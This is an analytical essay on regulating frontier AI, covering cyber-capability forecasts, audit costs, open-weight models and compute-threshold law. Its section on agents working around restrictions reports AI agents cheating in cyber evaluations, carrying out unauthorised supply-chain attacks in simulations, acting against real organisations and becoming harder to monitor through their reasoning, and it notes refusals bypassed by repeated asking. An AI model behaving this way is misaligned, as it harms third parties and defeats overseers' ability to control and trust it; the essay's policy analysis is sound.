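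AISI's forecasts have repeatedly been too low. It measures how long humans would take to do the cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had also expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

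Developers admit to similar doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Still, the surprises were about how fast models improved. Few people who followed the field would have been astonished that models were getting better at hacking, and the biology scores of GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly flat, so the next model may bring no leap. The possibility of sudden change is a reason to test every frontier model once it exists, but not to assume the worst of each one.

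### Costs that fall on other people

A developer collects the revenue from a release, but its customers and strangers suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong. Courts can make the developer pay compensation, but only up to what it has. For example, if a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage to society is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be worth its cost to society, but the company would save money by going without it.

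Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, does not close this gap, because it makes companies liable in more cases without giving them more money to pay damages. Compulsory insurance might close part of it if insurers were willing to cover losses that large. Rules that apply before a release have the advantage of not depending on anyone's ability to pay afterwards.

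The premise can be overstated, though. Bankruptcy is a strong deterrent, and so is losing customers after a much smaller incident. Developers have also held models back. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not share Mythos with the public because hackers could use it, and in June released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. This example does not show what a company with less money or patience would do in the same position.

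Even a careful developer has to weigh safeguards against the annoyance they cause. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them hit harmless requests, but continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The decision may have been right, but Anthropic also benefits from refusing fewer customers, and outsiders would have more reason to trust the decision if an auditor had checked it.

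### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after publication, but that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers barely needed to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it only occasionally declined a hacking task and they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

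Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective for open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive further training by somebody else. This concern is weaker for a closed model, although a theft of the weights would be as permanent as publishing them.

Open-weight models also raise the objection that, if they are only months behind, strict rules for closed models will not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long. AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On a set of 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

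One reply is that a few months are worth having. AISI describes them as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. An audit is more useful if it reveals a new capability at the start of this period than at the end.

The gap may also have widened again since the closed models' jump in spring 2026, and AISI says its comparison cannot predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish. The model performed significantly below the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that one test used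 41 vulnerabilities from Chrome's engine for running web programs, and that leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

Extending the rules to open-weight models would answer more of the objection, but only where a legislature can enforce them. A European or American law can keep companies from offering a Chinese model in their products, though it has little effect on a criminal who has already downloaded a copy. Extending the rules would also sacrifice some of the benefits of open weights. According to AISI, open weights let users run a model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change, and they let researchers do safety work that needs access to the weights.

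### Agents that work around restrictions

In December 2025 the British government announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI had seen early signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments, and none of its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026, however, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

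Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in which agents under test acted against real organisations. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents in one incident, at AISI, what was off limits on the internet, so not every incident involved an agent defying an instruction.

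A more capable agent can do more once it exceeds its limits, though more capable models are not necessarily more disobedient. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely in its automated tests as Opus 4.8, a model far behind it in developing software attacks, though such results are less reassuring if models can recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a version of the company's latest models for security research that was trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Capable models may also be harder to supervise. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

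Autonomy is also speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that AI is making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic and OpenAI each assessed their own models for this capability. Despite the estimated speedup, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz strongly disputes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

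### A worked example of expected harm

The premises say that a disaster could be very large, but most people who make the argument do not think that any particular release is likely to cause one. To compare a small chance of a great harm with a larger chance of a small one, risk analysts multiply the probability by the size of the harm. With invented numbers:

| System | Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
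|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| General system | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| General system, lower estimate | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100,000 | 0.1 |

On the first estimate, the general system is a hundred times less likely than the narrow tool to cause a disaster, but its expected toll is a hundred times higher, which would justify much stricter rules for it. If the general system's true chance of causing a disaster is one in a million, the two expected tolls are equal and this reason for treating the systems differently disappears. Even on the first estimate, a hundred narrow tools would have the same expected toll as one general system, so narrow tools can still matter as a group.

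The record of past releases cannot show whether the chance of a disaster is 0.01% or one in a million. If developers had released 100 comparable models without a disaster, the chance per release could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of releases. Ruling out 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000 releases, and each new model differs from those before it. Critics can fairly say that anyone free to choose the probability can justify any rule.

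An audit cannot measure the whole probability either, but it can measure parts of it. Suppose the 0.01% comes from a 1-in-10 chance that a capable group tries to misuse the model, a 1-in-10 chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 1-in-100 chance that it then succeeds. Testers can learn something about the last two, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI turned off the separate filters around an early version, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The full product still blocked every request, but the model would rarely have refused a user who got past the filters. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every time. Testers could tell that this was an improvement without knowing the overall chance of a biological disaster.

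*Trust but Verify* describes the wider difficulty as an evidence dilemma: governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. It proposes starting with rules that produce evidence. The invented example gives some support to this, since an audit that narrows the range of plausible probabilities is useful whether the true probability turns out to be high or low.

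### The cost of delay

Nobody benefits from a model while it is being audited. The delay also affects defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. OpenAI offers GPT‑6 Cyber to security teams to help them find flaws to repair. In biology, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller.

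The expected-harm example can include this. Suppose an audit would halve the general system's risk but delay its release by three weeks, and that the system would save 100 lives a year, perhaps by improving medical research. The delay would lose nearly 6 of those lives. If the chance of disaster is 0.01%, the audit saves an expected 5 lives, which roughly offsets the delay. If the chance is one in a million, the audit saves 0.05, and the delay is plainly not worth it. If the audit causes no delay, it reduces expected deaths in both cases.

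An audit need not take long or delay a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. But it tested for only one kind of risk, and auditing the whole company would take longer unless auditors did most of the work between releases.

Developers can also release a model to some people before others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This makes the downsides of caution much smaller, but it suits large organisations best. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the help more and be less able to get through an application.

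Delay matters more when open-weight models are close behind. If they catch up in four months regardless, a three-week wait uses up about a sixth of defenders' preparation time. This is a good reason to give defenders access during the audit.

### The advantage to large companies

An audit costs roughly the same regardless of the company's size. A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to a $1 billion development budget and 50% to a $10 million one. Established companies can afford the audit but their challengers may not, so strict rules could reduce competition for the companies they are meant to restrain.

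Limiting the rules to the frontier, where budgets are already large, removes much of the problem but not all of it. A newcomer would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor, and a developer that gives its weights away has less revenue to cover it. If the rules drove these developers out of a market, buyers there would probably pay more. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models did not get as far.

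Incumbents may also gain by shaping the rules. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) discusses a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the frontier companies. It would test models that the companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who helped set up the American government's testing centre, objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. A newcomer could also object that its rivals would fund the body testing its models.

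Taylor would rather have the government publish its tests and fund evaluators who work alongside developers. Public money would cover much of the cost for small companies, and published tests would help them predict their results. Open-weight developers would have a further advantage, since an evaluator can run a downloadable model without much help from its developer. None of this would help a newcomer if a regulator could refuse it permission to release its model.

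## Drawing the line by training compute

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models fall under their rules for frontier models, as did the 2023 US executive order on AI. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP) such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. It serves as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure, and most of the dispute is about how good a proxy it is.

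### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have observed between training compute and a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts data, and lower loss usually comes with better performance on useful tasks. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

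Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, has some evidence that capability rises with training compute. Many developers keep their compute secret, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. But the models in the trial differed in compute by a factor of more than 50, so models trained with more compute clearly do tend to score higher. Epoch did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

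The other advantages are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips it will need and for how long, but it can test a model only once the model exists. A company that rents out chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute thresholds are also harder to evade without harming the product. A developer might make a model do badly on a particular test and leave the product unharmed, but cutting compute without changing the training methods makes the model weaker.

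Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, using a 2024 rental price that they call rather optimistic. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one run, so a compute line automatically exempts most small developers. A fixed line will exempt fewer of them over time, though, because the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years.

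### Estimating a model's compute

For many language models, a simple approximation is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

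Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The first stage's 3.6 × 10^25 operations put the model above the EU's line of 10^25 and below the line of 10^26 in American state laws. Suppose the developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the good attempts. If this takes twice as much compute as the first stage and the law counts it, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the American line too.

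The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this method for some models and allow a second one based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them would take about six weeks to complete the first stage of the example. A regulator with the data centre's records could therefore check the developer's figure.

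"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, it would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as many, and would fall below the EU line. The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30% in compute estimates, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the line.

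### The lines in the law

| Law | Line | Which models | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | 10^23, as an indication | Models that generate language, or turn text into images or video | Operations that directly adjust the parameters |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | General-purpose models | In general, all compute that adds to the model's capabilities |
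| EU AI Act: modified model | One third of the original model's compute | General-purpose models that another company has changed | Compute spent on the change |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Foundation models, meaning broadly trained general-purpose ones | The original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded in January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Any model | Not specified |

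New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models that took more than $5 million of compute to distill from a frontier model. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The Commission set its lower threshold at 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The eight models it gives as examples used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission raised the threshold from the one in its draft guidelines because several of the small models used to set the draft figure were non-commercial research projects. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

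The rule for modified models rarely applies. A company that adapted the example model would have to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations before it took on a provider's duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so a firm that adapts a model to write radiology reports would fall far below the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. But when the original developer retrains its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however extensive the retraining, and adds the new compute to the old.

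### Rebutting the EU presumption

A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is exempt from the stricter EU rules only if its provider persuades the Commission that it poses no systemic risk. The provider would usually argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as test results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can later reverse an exemption if the facts change.

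The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This makes sense for a rule for choosing which models to examine, because the examination should test whether the safeguards work.

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, but the figure of 10^25 stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The provider of the example model, at 3.6 × 10^25, could have a better case each year that its model lacks such capabilities, as rivals release more capable ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

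### What goes into the count

The executive order did not explain which operations to count. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) showed how much leeway this left. If a developer combined several models it had trained separately, or continued training a model that somebody else had released, it was unclear whether all the earlier compute belonged in the total.

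The Commission's guidelines answer many of these questions for the EU. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the compute used to make all of them counts. So does the compute for generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), even for examples the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for safety tests, for failed experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, and for training separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

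Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning adds little compute, and developers would otherwise have to measure again after every small change. When they wrote in 2024, later training usually took around 1% of the pre-training compute. The highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. In the worked example, reinforcement learning also takes 200%. Their rule would leave that model's count at 3.6 × 10^25, too low for California's law, which covers the model under its own rule. Their approach is simpler, but it becomes hard to defend if developers do much of their training after the first stage.

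### Where compute and capability come apart

The most general problem is that cleaner data and better designs let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that first took 3.6 × 10^25 operations would take 1.2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below the EU line, even though the ability would be no less dangerous.

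Hooker supports this with results from a public ranking of open models. In two years, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Small models also often beat much larger ones, as when Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. The trend is real, but parameter counts exaggerate it, because small models can use a lot of compute if developers train them on enough data. One of the Commission's examples, with 600 million parameters, took 1.7 times as much compute as another with 3.8 billion, because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

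Distillation is a more deliberate way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller "student", which can be nearly as capable. The EU does not count the compute that went into the teacher. If the example model taught a student with 70 billion parameters, also on 15 trillion tokens, the student's training would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Having the teacher write a trillion tokens of private training data would add about 8 × 10^23, and the total would still be below 10^25. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this may not keep the student from being regulated, because the Act also allows models to be classified in other ways, such as by benchmarks. But a regulator would have to notice the student before classifying it this way.

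Training compute is a less reliable proxy for capability when models are trained with reinforcement learning, even if the law counts that compute, because the scaling laws behind the thresholds were not about this kind of training. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests in early 2025, but Epoch's list of models it believes exceed 10^25 FLOP includes o1 and not R1.

A training-compute threshold does not count compute spent at run time, though a model can answer better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Each token that the example model writes takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, two per parameter. An agent that wrote 10 million tokens during a long task would use about one part in 4.5 million of the training compute, so even very heavy use by one customer is tiny compared with the training run. Hooker adds that users can give a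 model documents that were not in its training data, including sensitive biological data.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as those above it. The gains level off, however, and if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual run-time compute, most of it might be of little use. Counting run-time compute toward the legal total would not be simple either, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. A developer could not know before release whether its model was above the threshold.

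Specialised models differ so much from general ones that a single line cannot suit both. According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and data quality matters much more to their capabilities. The executive order tried to allow for this with a separate line of 10^23. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that line by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower line by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, since a line low enough to cover the tools would also cover many laboratories.

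### How many models cross the lines

Developers may find training compute easy to measure, but outsiders often have to guess it. Epoch lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more for which it cannot rule this out. The newest entries are from mid-2025. On this list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. Epoch describes only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision.

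Forecasts expect the numbers to grow quickly:

| Forecast | Line | By when | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 (range 103–306) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (61–528) |

The first two rows come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and the others from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The low end of each Epoch range assumes that investment stalls, and the high end assumes that it booms. Epoch's forecast covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or among the best at something. It does not separately count later versions built on the same training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model.

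The list stops in mid-2025, so it cannot show whether the forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is on course. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross the EU's lower threshold in the coming months. This figure is rough, but it could mean as many models in part of one year as Epoch had found in more than two.

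Auditors' workload may grow more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models came from only 12 developers, seven of them American. An auditor who already knows a company's records and methods does not have to start again with each model.

### Pressure to move the EU line

In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would put the frontier between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27. The EU line, which started at the frontier, would now be less than a tenth of it. The American line started above every known model and would now be just under the frontier.

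It is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, because the same capability now takes less compute. Two reasons to raise it are cheaper chips, which let smaller companies reach it, and evidence that the models just above it are harmless. In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise it. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

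The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. It preferred to handle the question separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law, which led in July 2026 to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. Under California's law, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

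### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the weaknesses above but argue that a crude measure can still serve as a first filter. A compute line should pick out the models that deserve a closer look and leave alone the many more that almost certainly do not. Tests of the selected models can then show which precautions they need. Heim and Koessler compare this to American environmental regulators, who check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment. The cruder the measure, the cheaper and easier to reverse the resulting duties should be. By this reasoning, a compute line could trigger an audit, at least if the audit is not too burdensome, but it should not decide whether a developer may release the model.

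Besides the difficulty of counting compute, Hooker objected that no government had explained its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Two models can use the same compute and present very different risks if only one has had safety training. Hooker also thought that governments were using scarce expertise on hypothetical future models while almost every model in use went unexamined. Hooker concluded that thresholds as they stood were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

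Both sides rely on the same estimate that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Hooker argues that counting training operations therefore misses a large part of the risk. Heim and Koessler reply that a factor of 20 is little more than one order of magnitude, so a regulator can allow for it by setting the line about ten times lower. They also doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations.

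Later events have supported each side on different points. No known model had reached the executive order's threshold when Hooker wrote, but Grok-3, released in February 2025, did. The Commission has also closed many of the counting loopholes. But reasoning models have made training compute a worse guide to capability, and the EU is having the trouble with a fixed threshold that Hooker predicted.

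Defending the compute line as a filter also works better for the harmless models it catches than for the dangerous ones it misses. The provider of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU can ask to leave the stricter regime. But nobody has to examine a dangerous model below the line. The EU can designate such models, but this helps only once somebody has become suspicious. The gap matters less if the audit is meant to give defenders time to prepare, as long as new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models.

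Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index combining several measures of risk. The yearly adjustment would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also release a model from scrutiny when enough stronger ones appeared, even if it could still help someone break into a hospital's network. Developers would also have less advance notice, because a company planning a training run can calculate its own compute but cannot know what competitors will release that year.

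## Drawing the line by capability, risk or company size

Lawmakers use training compute because it is easy to count, but they are worried about what a model can do and how much harm could follow. They could instead try to measure those things directly, compare each model with its rivals, count its users, or go by the size of its developer. These rules would cover different models, and developers would learn at different times whether they were covered.

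### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. Large developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model counted as "High" in biology if it gave people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2).

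California's SB 53 lets large developers word their own risk thresholds. They must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025). One such risk is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

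Phrases like "meaningful assistance" become usable thresholds only when somebody chooses a test and a cutoff score. If the developer chooses both, it can set the cutoff just above its own model's score, test half-heartedly, or revise the threshold when a model gets close.

The US government also has a capability threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order from June, directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model still under development. Sharing models under the order is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the assessment and may not learn the result.

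Keeping a test secret makes it harder for companies to train a model to fail it, but also makes it harder for them to plan. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that companies wanted to know early whether their models were likely to be covered. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October.

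### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

Capability thresholds are circular. If a law requires audits only for models that can break into a well-defended network, somebody has to test a model's hacking ability before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Testing every model thoroughly would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. This matters because the public depends heavily on developers' own research to learn what their models can do. Dangerous traits are also hardest to measure while a model is still in training, and experts disagree about which traits should cause concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider special duties for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but would write such a rule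 cautiously.

The usual solution is to use training compute as an easy first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using capability tests to decide which of the selected models need more safeguards, or whether the developer should pause. They consider risk estimates the ideal basis for that decision but still too unreliable, so for now they recommend using the estimates mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

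Screening models first could make audits much cheaper overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 models a year pass the compute filter, a short screening test costs $50,000 and a full audit costs $5 million. If ten models show enough ability in screening to need an audit, the total is $60 million, made up of $10 million for screening and $50 million for audits. Auditing all 200 would cost $1 billion.

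Developers follow a similar sequence internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a capability assessment followed by an assessment of safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. This sequence solves the cost problem, but developers would still have a reason to do badly at screening. The law would have to make screening compulsory and require an outsider to run or check it.

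### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

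Engineers can base such estimates on long records of how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability that testers can measure. Suppose a regulator will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model helps somebody release a biological weapon. Analysts estimate that there is a 1-in-20 chance per year that a capable group tries to use the model for this, and a 1-in-10 chance that the group gets past the safeguards. The chance of both is 1 in 200, so the model may raise the group's chance of success by at most two percentage points:

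0.0001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.02

Testers could then look for signs that a model helps this much. But if the true chance of an attempt is 1 in 2, the limit falls to 0.2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

Even rough risk estimates have some uses. They let a regulator set the same risk limit for hacking and biology, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately might allow much more risk in one field than in the other. They also make people consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict.

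A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The company can still manipulate the risk estimate by assuming fewer attackers or more effective safeguards. Someone also has to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide this, but they encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds in the meantime.

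### Distance from the best model

Another option is to define the frontier by comparing models. Brundage and colleagues do this with their one-year rule, which relies on general tests. They also quote the Frontier Model Forum's rule, under which a general-purpose model is at the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

The two rules usually cover the same models, but the Forum's rule allows comparisons on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a general model with mediocre overall scores could qualify by being exceptionally good at hacking. It also compares models only with widely deployed ones, which outsiders can test. If "the best" under the one-year rule includes models that companies keep to themselves, other developers cannot know exactly where the line is.

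Both rules move automatically as models improve, but not always sensibly. Suppose the best score on a set of tests rises from 60 to 80 in a year. A model that now scores 65 is less than a year behind. If the best score had risen only from 79 to 80, the same model, with the same abilities, would be outside the frontier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems remain covered when progress slows, and many more are covered when it speeds up.

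Developers can run the tests themselves before release, and outsiders can repeat many of them afterwards. But the result depends on the choice of tests, and developers have an incentive to argue for tests their models do badly on. A rival's release can also suddenly change a model's status.

### Number of users

A rule based on user numbers reflects how far a model's flaws could spread. The European Commission considers reach as one factor when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk under the AI Act. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

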